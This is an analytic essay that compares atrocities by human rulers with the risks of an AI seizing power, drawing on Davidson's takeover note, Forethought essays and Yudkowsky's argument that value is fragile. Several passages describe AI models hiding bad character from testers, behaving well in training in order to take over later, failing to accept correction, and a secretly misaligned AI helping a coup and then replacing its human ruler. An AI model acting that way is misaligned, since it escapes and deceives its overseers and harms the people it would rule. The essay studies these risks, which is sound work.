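Stalin is one of Althaus and Baumann's main cases. He repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends, and he gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Khrushchev and Gorbachev rose through the same party and broadly shared his ideology, but they did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann take this as a sign that personality matters as well as doctrine. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Khrushchev's colleagues had lived through Stalin's terror and had good reason to avoid another.

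*What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a 1-to-5 scale of dark traits. This is a substantial gap, but the candidates answered only six questions, all about themselves, and politicians differ from students in many other ways. In a study of 1,526 people, those who supervised others at work were slightly more narcissistic. But psychopathy is also associated with prison and homelessness, so some of these traits can prevent a career as easily as help it.

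Althaus and Baumann acknowledge a weakness in the historical evidence, which is that people look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who has caused great harm. Mao may have been a sadist, but the case for it is also weaker than the case about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann cite Chang and Halliday's biography for the claim that he enjoyed watching torture. They also rely on a book by Dikötter that Ó Gráda compares to that biography in style and considers unreliable with data.

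If selection is the main explanation, premise 4 is true of people in general and false of many who end up ruling them. Even "people in general" may be too generous. *What is malevolence?* mentions a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. (Ticking a box is easier than torturing somebody, so this probably overstates the danger.)

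Something similar could happen with AI. Developers keep the systems that score well, and customers pay for the ones they like. If manipulating people improved scores or sales, developers and customers would be selecting for manipulation without meaning to. *What is malevolence?* leaves open how far training selects for such traits. It also mentions a cruder possibility, a sign error that would reward a model for behaviour its developers wanted to discourage.

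AI has one advantage over human rulers like Stalin, whose character nobody designed. Developers choose what to train a model on and can test it thousands of times before giving it any authority. How much this helps depends on how well they can detect bad character in a model that has an incentive to hide it. People are not very good at detecting hidden bad character in each other. President Truman met Stalin and came away with the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements.

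### What power does to people

Decent people may also become worse once they have power. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt. In one of the experiments they cite, Bendahan and colleagues (2015, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*) put some participants in charge of others and let them decide what everyone would earn. Leaders could choose a payout that was good for the group, or one that gave themselves more but left the group with less overall.

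The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much discretion. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more of either were more likely to take money at the group's expense. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst.

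The samples were reasonably large, and real money was at stake. But taking a little extra from strangers in a laboratory is far less serious than a massacre, and nobody in the experiment held power for years or had enemies who wanted it back. Cislak and colleagues (2018), whom Althaus and Baumann also cite, found that holding a high position is harmful only in some respects. Power over other people went with more aggression, but a feeling of control over one's own life went with less.

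The most famous experiment in this area is also one of the weakest. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had about two dozen young men play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He stopped the experiment after six days because some of the guards had become abusive. He had no comparison group. Recordings later showed that his team had urged at least one guard to be tougher, so the guards may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

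Robert Mugabe's career shows how hard it is to tell whether power has changed somebody. When Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, he promised reconciliation with his former enemies. From 1983 his Fifth Brigade killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, perhaps as many as 20,000. Power may have corrupted him in those three years. But by October 1980, only six months after independence, he had already agreed to have North Korea train the brigade, so he may have been ruthless all along and waited until it was safe to show it.

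If power only removes the fear of punishment, an AI could go bad the way Mugabe may have. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, for example, cooperates with people only as long as it needs them. If power changes what people want, the causes may be peculiar to humans, such as hormones or years of flattery. An AI has no testosterone, and a model that has stopped learning can't slowly get used to being obeyed, though one that keeps learning might. A language model might also have learned from the history and fiction in its training data that rulers with absolute power usually become tyrants, and behave like one itself.

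### When morality demands killing

Some of the worst killers have had a conscience and followed it. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to his generals in Posen (now Poznań, Poland) about the extermination of the Jews. He praised them for staying decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together. He also said that the SS had taken the victims' wealth for the state, and that no SS man had the right to keep even a watch or a cigarette for himself.

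Himmler was applying familiar values here, since most people admire honesty and steadiness under strain. He left Jews out of the group his men had obligations to, and treated killing them as a hard duty to that group.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses Himmler's speech and distinguishes a person's moral principles from their sympathy, the feeling for a particular person that makes one want to help. Mark Twain's Huck Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but he feels for Jim and can't do it. Huck's sympathy defeats his bad morality, and Bennett thinks the opposite happened in Himmler. He takes Himmler's distress to be real, partly because of reports that Himmler suffered from stomach convulsions and other ailments that may have had psychological causes. Bennett advises people to test their principles against their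 sympathies, as well as the other way round.

Himmler had reasons to exaggerate his distress to an audience of accomplices. But another part of the speech is harder to dismiss as exaggeration. He complained that millions of Germans approved of getting rid of the Jews, but each wanted an exception for one decent Jew. So ordinary sympathy was common enough to annoy him, though it saved very few people. A ruler with no sympathy, whose followers were machines like himself, wouldn't have had even this problem.

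In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai make the much broader claim that people who commit violence usually feel that it is right, or even that they are obliged to do it. They say violence usually serves to create, protect or repair relationships as the violent person thinks they should be. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, a gang avenges a member because an attack on one is an attack on all, and a man fights a duel to get even. Their examples come from many periods and cultures, and include honour killings, lynchings, initiation rites and wars.

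By "moral" they mean only that the violent person believes the violence is right, not that it is justified. Their evidence is largely examples chosen to fit their thesis, and violent people often invent a noble motive afterwards. So the book doesn't establish what share of violence has moral motives, though it does make it hard to believe that such motives are rare. People with dark traits can have moral motives too. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he had any power, and that Hitler, a vegetarian for moral reasons, lectured his colleagues at dinner about the suffering of animals.

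This explanation weakens premise 4 the most. In the other cases, one can say that the ruler lacked some human value or failed to act on it. But revenge, loyalty to one's own people and the punishment of traitors are human values, and plenty of people still hold them on reflection. An AI that learned its values from human writing could learn these too, along with the habit of deciding that some group doesn't matter. An AI that learned nothing from us would have no urge to avenge or punish anybody. It might kill people for their land, but it wouldn't think they deserved to suffer.

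### Good aims and false reports

The Great Leap is the best candidate for a catastrophe that started with good intentions. In 1957 China was one of the poorest countries in the world, possibly the poorest, and had a long history of famine. Life had improved since the revolution, and Ó Gráda writes that this success encouraged false optimism. Mao wanted to catch up with Britain in fifteen years. Most people would have wanted more industry and an end to poverty for China.

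Bad information was partly to blame. Local officials risked punishment for reporting poor harvests, so they reported enormous ones. According to EBSCO, the government announced 375 million tons of grain in one year when farmers had produced about 200 million. The state then took grain from the villages to feed the cities and pay for machinery from abroad. People starved because the remaining grain was in the wrong places. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole still had, on average, almost three times as much as it needed to prevent mass starvation.

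Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from regions that grew more. Suppose two counties of equal size each need 33 tons of grain to feed everyone. Planners expect the fertile county to grow 100 tons and the poor one to grow 60, so they demand 50 tons from the fertile county and 10 from the poor one, to leave each with 50. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The fertile county grows 80 tons, hands over 50 and keeps 30, which isn't enough. The poor county grows 48, hands over 10 and keeps 38. Together the counties still have enough grain to feed everyone, but people starve in the one that grew more.

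Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the provincial data. Death rates were higher where farmers produced more food per person, but only during the famine years. They estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of all the deaths. They also cite work by Kung and Chen that attributes about 16% to the political radicalism of local leaders, and neither cause required anyone to intend the deaths.

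A government that listened to complaints could have changed the quotas. At a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the follies of the Leap. Mao removed him from office, and a campaign against others who agreed with him followed. The death rate peaked the next spring. According to Ó Gráda, Mao did not receive graphic reports from Xinyang, a district in Henan province, until October 1960, and they visibly shook him. Concessions to the peasants followed. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, supported the Leap until April 1961, when he visited his home village, saw the effects and immediately became one of its harshest critics.

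Ó Gráda doesn't excuse Mao, but he thinks "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" are not quite the same as deliberately starving millions of people. He contrasts most of the deaths with those in the gas chambers, which the Nazi leadership ordered. Other writers put more weight on violence. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* notes that officials beat people to death for supposedly hoarding grain or trying to escape to the cities. Dikötter estimates that 2.5 million or more people were beaten or tortured to death, which Ó Gráda regards as a weakly supported guess.

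It is only partly true that Mao shared his subjects' values and failed them anyway. He was ignorant largely because he had made it dangerous to tell him things, and a man who cared much about whether peasants were starving would have wanted to know. Liu is a better example of someone whose concern for others did little good while he had false beliefs. Once he saw what had happened in his own village, that concern led him to turn against the policy. A ruler who didn't care about the peasants might have looked at the same village and asked only whether it was meeting its quota.

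A superintelligence would presumably not believe that a harvest was twice its real size. One of Caplan's readers similarly thought bad governments less dangerous than a bad AI because such governments suppress information, which makes them stupider. But an AI with good intentions could still be wrong about something important, such as what people want or what would be good for them. If it dismissed objections as ignorance, or if its only advisers were copies of itself with the same mistaken belief, it would recreate the situation at Lushan. This could happen even if its developers had succeeded in giving it human values.

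### The king who wanted rubber

Leopold II doesn't fit well under any of these headings. He wanted money from the Congo, a place he never visited, first from ivory and then from wild rubber. He told the rest of Europe that he was fighting the slave trade and bringing civilisation, but he wasn't trying to build a better society there, and there's little sign that he hated the people who lived there.

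His officials set quotas for rubber, which people had to gather from vines in the forest. Soldiers took women hostage until the men came back with enough, and burned villages that refused. Officers worried that the soldiers would waste ammunition on hunting, so they demanded a severed hand as proof that each bullet had killed somebody. Soldiers who had missed, or had shot an animal, sometimes cut hands off the living to make up the number. Men who spent all their time collecting rubber couldn't hunt or tend their fields, and people starved.

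Leopold's rule of the Congo is the human case that most resembles the fear about AI. He treated the Congolese as a means of getting rubber, much as Yudkowsky's machine treats people as a source of atoms. His officers' rule about hands is also an example of something AI researchers worry about, a badly chosen measure that people satisfied in a horrible way. The desire to be rich, an ordinary human goal, was enough to cause all this.

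The Congo is evidence about indifference, and it confirms premise 3. If a man who was merely indifferent to his subjects could do this from another continent, there is good reason to fear a machine that is indifferent to everybody. The Congo therefore doesn't show that AI could hardly be worse. It does count against premise 4, since Leopold's human nature evidently gave him no concern for these people that affected how he ruled them.

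The damage was also limited because Leopold depended on Congolese labour and on public opinion. Only the Congolese could collect his rubber, so killing all of them would have ruined him. Missionaries, the British consul Roger Casement and a shipping clerk, E. D. Morel, publicised what was going on, and in 1908 the outcry led the Belgian state to take the colony away from him. Those campaigners had human sympathies too. An AI that did not need human labour and could ignore public opinion would have neither of Leopold's reasons to hold back.

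### Most rulers were not mass killers

Somebody who accepts premise 4 can fairly object that these are extreme cases. Most of the thousands of kings, presidents and prime ministers in history never ordered anything like a genocide. Even in a crisis, mass murder is not the usual outcome. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, the political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 internal wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, a little over a quarter.

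Some rulers with few limits on their power have also behaved well. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew, and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited a dictator's powers in 1975 and helped turn the country into a democracy. They also include Kemal Atatürk, a more debatable example because his government killed thousands of people in the Dersim region in 1937 and 1938. It would be strange to find such people in power if human values had no effect on how rulers behave.

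Most human rulers have not killed millions of people, which is good evidence against the view that they are nearly always monsters. But it doesn't show how much of their restraint came from values. Many faced courts, rivals or armies that might have turned on them, and most had little to gain from a massacre. A ruler can also do great harm without killing millions. A more relevant comparison for AI is the much smaller group of rulers whom nobody could stop, which includes most of those named in this history, though not all of that group behaved like Stalin. There is no record of AI rulers to compare with theirs.

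Another answer is that humanity has outlived every one of these men. Even the Chinese famine killed well under a tenth of the population, and people rebuilt their lives in the countries that suffered most. On this view, there is a limit to how bad human rule gets, and there might not be one for AI rule. This is partly persuasive, because tyrants want subjects, taxes and soldiers, and most want to leave something behind. But the historical record can't prove that such a limit exists, because we could only be here to study it if no ruler had killed everyone.

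For most of history, rulers also lacked the means to destroy humanity. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and supplies, whatever this would mean for the survivors, but Albert Speer and many local officials did not carry it out. In 1957 Mao told a gathering of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. China had no nuclear weapons then. No government has used one in war since 1945, which is somewhat reassuring about the people who had them, but that is a short period for judging such a risk.

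Humanity also outlived these rulers. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors began releasing prisoners, and within a few years of Mao's in 1976, Chinese peasants were farming their own plots again. Nobody had to defeat either man or persuade him that he was wrong. An AI wouldn't grow old, and Althaus and Baumann worry that future technology might stop human dictators from ageing too.

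## The case that a human who seized power could be worse than an AI that did

Stalin and Mao ruled through millions of other people, who could disobey, mislead or outlive them. Somebody who took over with obedient AI would depend much less on other people. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, released in January 2025 and revised that May, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson asked whether such a person would be worse than an AI that seized power for itself.

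Davidson takes both dangers seriously and ends up "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". He includes several of the best arguments against this view. Forethought presents the piece as a rough research note and warns that it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

### What evolution rewards and what developers reward

Davidson begins by comparing ordinary people with today's AI models. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the models are patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to which behaviour was rewarded in each case. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Experience often reinforces that selfishness, for example when somebody takes the credit for a colleague's work and gets promoted. Culture has become better at punishing selfishness, but people still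 benefit from its subtler forms.

A language model also starts by learning from text that contains plenty of selfishness and cruelty. But developers then train it to be "helpful, honest and harmless", mostly by having people rate its answers and making the kinds they rate highly more likely. Nobody sets out to reward it for being selfish. Developers can also watch a model much more closely than a parent can watch a child, and they can read at least some of its reasoning. They will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, but Davidson expects them to reward good behaviour on a scale that no human has experienced.

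One weakness is that raters can only reward an answer for looking good. Davidson accepts that as AI systems overtake people, developers may increasingly reward them for making their work seem better than it is. He hopes developers can "bootstrap" by using AI systems they trust to help check slightly more capable ones, and so on. A commenter thought it quite unlikely that anyone could detect selfishness in a superhuman system. Davidson asked why bootstrapping from human level wouldn't work, and the question is still open.

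Evolution can also be used as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises the view of Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Like Langosco and colleagues, Harms points out that humans don't mainly want what evolution selected them for, and he expects AI training to miss its target by default too. He thinks even preferences we agree with would become distorted as an AI repeatedly improved itself, and that the AI would eventually attempt a violent takeover.

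Both men could be right about evolution. Human cruelty doesn't show that developers will fail to make an AI kind, because they are at least trying to, and evolution had no such aim. But Harms's example does show that a process can reward one thing for a very long time and produce a creature that wants something else.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at Forethought, makes a more confident version of Davidson's comparison. Developers build AI with moral aims in mind, while evolution had no such aims, so the blogger doesn't think AI's virtue is limited in the way that humans' is. The essay recommends giving AI most high-stakes decisions. But it says people should first have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming and test it on smaller jobs, such as running a company, whereas an AI that seized power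 would not have waited to pass those tests.

### The ones who actually take over

Most people would never try to seize a country, and developers hope the same will be true of most AI systems. Davidson therefore says we should compare the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a longer report, names the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. Davidson expects anyone who went through with one to be self-obsessed and high in dark triad traits. An AI takeover would also be a bad sign about the AI, because it would mean that its developers' methods had failed.

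Learning that someone has seized power is worse news about their values the less sure we were of those values beforehand. Davidson thinks we know roughly how much human values vary, since most people like friendship, games and happiness. He expects AI values to be better on average, but he is much less sure about them. He draws a graph with a curve for each and a line marking how bad someone's values must be for them to seize power. In his graph, the AIs below that line would, on average, make worse use of the future than the humans below it.

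Some numbers make this easier to follow. All the numbers here are invented, and none of them comes from Davidson. Score values on a scale where higher means better by human standards. Human scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a spread, or standard deviation, of 1. AI scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. Anyone who scores below −1 seizes power. The average score of those below a cutoff *c* is

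average = μ − σ × φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean and σ the spread, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve to the left of *z*. For humans, *z* is −1 and the fraction is about 1.53, so the average human who seizes power scores about −1.5. For AI systems, *z* is about −0.67 and the fraction is about 1.27, so the average AI system that seizes power scores 1 − 3 × 1.27, or about −2.8.

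In this example, the typical AI is nicer than the typical human, but the AI that takes over is much worse than the human who does. This is because only the least nice AIs and humans take over, and the least nice AIs are much worse than the least nice humans.

### Bad values or a failure to cooperate

After drawing the graph, Davidson says the line isn't quite the right way to think about it, because someone with wonderful aims could also gain from taking over and using the whole world's resources to pursue them. People mostly hold back because they have a drive to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's property and freedom. The closest equivalent in an AI system is corrigibility, a willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down. So an AI takeover would mainly be evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, and weaker evidence about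 the AI's other values.

To put this into the example, give everyone a second score for cooperativeness. Those who seize power are now the ones more than one standard deviation below the average for their own kind, which is about 16% of humans and 16% of AI systems. (Far fewer people than that would really attempt a coup.) How bad their values are depends on ρ, the correlation between cooperativeness and good values:

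average = μ − 1.53 × ρ × σ

These would-be rulers are 1.53 standard deviations below average in cooperativeness. If the correlation is 0.3 for AI systems and 0.8 for humans, the average AI that seizes power scores about −0.4 and the average human about −1.2. The human is now worse, although the two curves for values have not changed.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations show.

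| Invented assumptions | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Bad values alone decide who seizes power | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Low cooperativeness decides; correlation 0.8 for humans, 0.3 for AI | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Low cooperativeness decides; correlation 0.3 for both | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Low cooperativeness decides; correlation 0.8 for humans, 0.6 for AI | −1.2 | −1.7 |
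| Low cooperativeness decides; correlation 0.8 for humans, 0.3 for AI; AI mean 0 instead of 1 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

With a human correlation of 0.8, the AI is worse again on average once its own correlation passes about 0.49. Even when the AI is better on average, it can be more likely to produce a very bad outcome. With correlations of 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AI, about 18% of the AI systems that seize power score below −3, compared with less than 1% of the humans. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes might therefore still choose the human.

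### How closely the two go together

One reason to expect a high correlation in humans is that a man callous enough to betray his colleagues and shoot protesters on his way to power will probably be callous once he has it. But 0.8 may be too high, because some people break the law to overthrow a tyrant out of concern for his victims, and Himmler served his own state loyally while organising mass murder.

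A low correlation between corrigibility and good values in AI would make sense if developers taught the two separately and they could fail for different reasons. Davidson mentions an idea he associates with MIRI, that corrigibility is "unnatural". Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal, even curing diseases, has a reason to keep that goal unchanged. So developers might make an AI kind and still fail to make it accept correction.

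But a language model may not learn its traits separately. According to Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026), there is evidence that further training makes a model adopt a coherent persona, and that the text it first learned from affects which one. Many honest, cooperative and law-abiding characters in that text also care about other people. Forethought worries that a model trained only to do as it is told might adopt the persona of a sociopath, who doesn't care about anybody. Forethought isn't sure how convincing this worry is.

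If personas do work this way, they are a problem for Davidson's correction. An AI that had stopped cooperating would quite likely have stopped being kind too, so the correlation in AIs would be closer to the one in humans, and an AI takeover would be worse if it happened. But personas would also make a takeover less likely, because a few good traits would bring others with them and make decency easier to train.

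### What automated tasks might teach

The example also assumes that AI values are better than human values on average. Davidson is not sure this will last. The supply of internet text is running out, so he expects a very large part of future training to consist of tasks such as games, programming and AI research, scored by a program. These tasks reward drives that make an AI productive, such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything the job doesn't strictly require, possibly including kindness to people. If an AI with mainly these drives took over, he thinks, it might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

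Developers could finish with training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it would be small compared with everything else. Davidson doesn't know whether doing it last would make up for its small size. He expects such systems to care somewhat about people, and not to be selfish unless somebody accidentally rewards selfishness. They might waste large parts of the future and still create a lot of value.

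He also expects the problem to vary by industry. An AI that works as a counsellor or teacher will get plenty of training in how to treat people, while one that does logistics or engineering may get very little. He suggests training a programming AI inside a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes scoring how it treats them.

In the invented example, lowering the AI mean from 1 to 0 makes the human the better ruler again, even with the correlations that favour AI. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends heavily on AI staying decent through training that mostly rewards other things.

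### If alignment is hard

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made much the same point in the discussion of Davidson's note. He thought that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. In early 2025 he guessed that it would be easy enough if developers kept to training models on text, plus a small amount of training on feedback. But he expected them to use much more reinforcement learning based on results, which he thought would probably make alignment much harder. Developers have since moved in that direction.

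Davidson agreed that how hard alignment is affects how likely an AI takeover is, but his note is about how bad a takeover would be. When he asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects that too, Hubinger said it does, because it determines both whether an AI's values lead it to take over and how bad those values are.

Hubinger seems to be right about this. If alignment is hard, the average AI starts with worse values, and a training method that fails at corrigibility has probably failed at much else too. Both make the AI ruler worse in the invented example. Davidson can still say that good values might be easier to train than corrigibility, but that would have to be true of the methods developers will use.

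One commenter agreed with Hubinger that more reinforcement learning would make alignment harder, but not by enough to make Davidson wrong. This commenter thought that training data matters much more for alignment than a network's built-in tendencies, so developers can control an AI's values through its data. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals were, because that is how it would reach a position to pursue them. Good and bad goals would then produce the same behavior in training, and a takeover wouldn't be much evidence about the AI's values, because there was never a good reason to think they were better than ours. Developers can reasonably hope to control an AI's values through its data if those values form before it understands that it is in training, but much less so if it already has other goals and knows what its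 trainers want to see.

The same dispute came up again in 2026, after Forethought published *AI character is a big deal*. The essay argues that the character developers aim for could make an AI takeover less likely. For example, developers might find it easier to instil a dislike of AI systems holding power than a preference for one very specific outcome. They could also aim for several independent safety traits, so that safety wouldn't depend on any one of them. The essay adds that if a takeover happened anyway, the AI might have kept some good values, which would make its rule less bad.

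In the comments on *AI character is a big deal*, a critic objected that the essay seemed to assume a trained character would carry over to situations unlike those in training. The critic found Claude, Anthropic's model, much nicer to talk to than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but not noticeably better behaved when writing code. A co-author replied that work on AI character would be useless only if the character developers aimed for had no predictable effect on the one they got, and called that view very extreme. The co-author put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10%, but accepted that the essay should have said this work is less valuable if alignment is very hard.

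### Goals that humans might not recognise

Another reason an AI ruler might not be so bad, Davidson argues, is that humans and AI systems both learn the high-level concepts into which the world naturally divides. So he expects even an AI that takes over to pursue goals that people would recognise and mostly approve of.

A commenter on Davidson's note called this fundamentally mistaken. Reinforcement learning often produces goals that the trainers never intended, as with the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the commenter saw no reason to expect such goals to make sense to humans. Another participant answered that these experiments show an AI caring about something its trainers didn't want, but not something that human concepts can't describe, since "run to the right" is easy to describe. The critic accepted this but still expected the goals of more complex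 systems to be harder to understand, while saying that this was only an intuition.

The participant who had defended Davidson on this point also offered some evidence against him. Researchers sometimes write a plain description of what part of a neural network does, then replace that part with a component that behaves as described. The replacement often doesn't work, so the network's concepts may not match ours as well as Davidson hopes.

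But even if they match perfectly, Davidson still needs the goals to be good ones. A machine that wanted only paperclips would be a terrible ruler, even though everyone understands what a paperclip is. He expects the goals to be good because he thinks developers will try hard and largely succeed, which people who think alignment is hard deny.

He does have a good answer to a related worry, that an AI's values might become strange as it learned more about the world. People a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and many of their descendants no longer think so. Human values will probably keep changing as people learn more, so this problem isn't unique to AI.

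### Which way the arguments point

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, had commented on an early version of Davidson's note. He pointed out that readers were taking "might be worse" in its title to mean "will be worse in expectation". Based on the arguments, he thought a human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty.

Davidson doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get, so people can read the same list and reach opposite conclusions. A human takeover looks less bad if uncertainty about AI values matters most, but an AI takeover may look less bad if the difference between corrigibility and other values matters most. Davidson makes a good case that a human takeover might be worse, since that requires only a real chance of getting a sufficiently bad human. His case that it would be worse on average is much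 weaker, because it depends on how well future AIs are trained, and he has serious doubts about that.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is also more pessimistic about AI rule than Davidson is. It considers takeovers in which AI systems go badly against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. It says the future would probably be much less good even if people survived, whereas Davidson expects such systems would still create large amounts of value. It doesn't say whether a human dictator would do better.

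### What secure power might do to a human

Davidson thinks a human usurper could improve after winning. Many bad people do harm to get something, such as money or safety from rivals. A ruler with the whole world and very advanced technology already has those things, and so has less reason to mistreat anybody. Sadists and people seeking revenge are exceptions, because they want the suffering itself.

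*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay, goes much further and argues that power has corrupted rulers because it was never secure. They feared rivals, they could lose everything, and their advisers flattered them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would fear nobody and could learn the truth by asking. Leopold mistreated the Congolese to get rubber, but such a ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The essay predicts that most people would slowly become better in this position. It gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results and a 1–10% chance that the person in control is truly horrible.

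This is a fair reading of some of the history. Greed explains much of what happened in the Congo, and false reports made the Chinese famine worse. But this reading does less to explain people who kill because they think it is right. The essay says that probably nobody can hold a grudge for centuries and that honest criticism would probably change most rulers' minds, but it also says that long reflection mainly makes a person's values more consistent. That would be very bad in someone whose values were cruel to begin with. As the essay says, its evidence from psychology is indirect, and its percentages are guesses about a situation nobody has been in.

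The essay mainly compares one ruler with a world in which many people control powerful AI, so it doesn't try to show that a human ruler would be better than an AI ruler. Still, if it is right that security would improve a human ruler by calming fears and rivalries that evolution produced, that strengthens Kokotajlo's side of the argument. An AI that had seized power would be just as secure, but it might have no such fears to calm and no better character for security to bring out.

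Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make extremely damaging mistakes, for example in handling threats from other powerful agents. An AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make them, and he calls this difference "a very big deal". But he says a human who followed AI advice would do equally well. The human in this comparison has very capable AI, so the difference matters only if the ruler ignores its advice.

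### When one takeover leads to the other

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Davidson described how a head of state might use AI to seize power without needing a brilliant strategy. The government is in a hurry to put AI into the army because of tension with a rival country. The head of state insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have, and punishes officials who object. Once the robots are loyal to one person, that person can ignore courts and protesters.

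In the same interview he ranked such coups second in importance among the dangers from AI, behind AI takeover. This ranking is compatible with his note, because AI takeover could be more important by being more likely, even if it would be somewhat less bad. He added that extra effort on preventing coups would do more good because so few people work on it.

The interviewer suggested that solving alignment might not stop such a coup, since the head of state needs AI that obeys. Davidson replied that the coup could also succeed with alignment unsolved, as long as the head of state believed the AI was loyal. A secretly misaligned AI could help him take control of the country and then use the same army to replace him.

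## Whether human beings share values closely enough for it to matter

In comparing the two takeovers, Davidson assumed that we know roughly how much human values vary, and that they don't vary enormously. Premise 4, that human rulers at least share our values, depends on the same assumption. If people differ from each other nearly as much as an AI would differ from them, it matters little to everyone else that a ruler is human. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that small differences in values can be disastrous, and meant it as a warning about AI.

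### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morality. He had no objection to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand. But he thought only something like human values would produce such a galaxy. Without them he expected a dull universe, such as one full of paperclips.

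Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people most enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third, which Yudkowsky wasn't sure is possible, might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He thinks any one of these omissions would ruin the future, though he allows that some others wouldn't.

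Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is only one way to decide how much time to spend looking for something better and how much to spend on the best thing found so far. Most machines with a fixed goal would have no use for novelty itself, so they would look around for a while and then keep repeating the best option.

Yudkowsky was sometimes more forgiving of differences in values. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value, but adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. Nearly all humans meet that standard, apart from those with very little sympathy. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes a much stricter statement, in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte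 description of worthwhile happiness and says that starting to alter it would rapidly reduce the value of what an AI made from it. Few humans could pass that test, because hardly any two people would write the same description.

### How a small difference could grow

The argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In "extremal Goodhart", two measures agree in ordinary cases but disagree in extreme ones. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) gives the example of height and basketball ability. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a glandular disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

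Suppose an AI's values and yours rank ordinary situations in nearly the same way. While the AI is weak, it can choose only among ordinary situations, so it picks ones you like. Once it is extremely powerful, it can choose among vastly more possible worlds, most of them unlike anything you or it has encountered. If the two rankings are unrelated for those unfamiliar worlds, you should expect the one the AI ranks best to be about as good by your standards as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. Carlsmith gives the argument in roughly this form but doesn't think it is airtight. He says its defenders still need to explain when and why the two rankings would diverge.

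How much it matters that a ruler shares only some of your values depends on how those values combine. In a simple example, a ruler has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, *p*, and knowledge, *k*. You care about both, but he cares only about pleasure, so he chooses *p* = 100 and *k* = 0. If your values are √*p* + √*k*, pleasure and knowledge count separately, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. His choice is then worth 10 to you, which is 71% of the value of the best choice, an even split worth about 14.1. If your values are √(*p* × *k*), pleasure without knowledge is worth nothing to you, so his choice is worth zero, while an even split would be worth 50.

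Suppose instead that a parliament lets him move only five units away from an even split. His values are the same, but he can no longer push them to an extreme, so he picks 55 and 45. On either formula, you get more than 99% of the best possible result.

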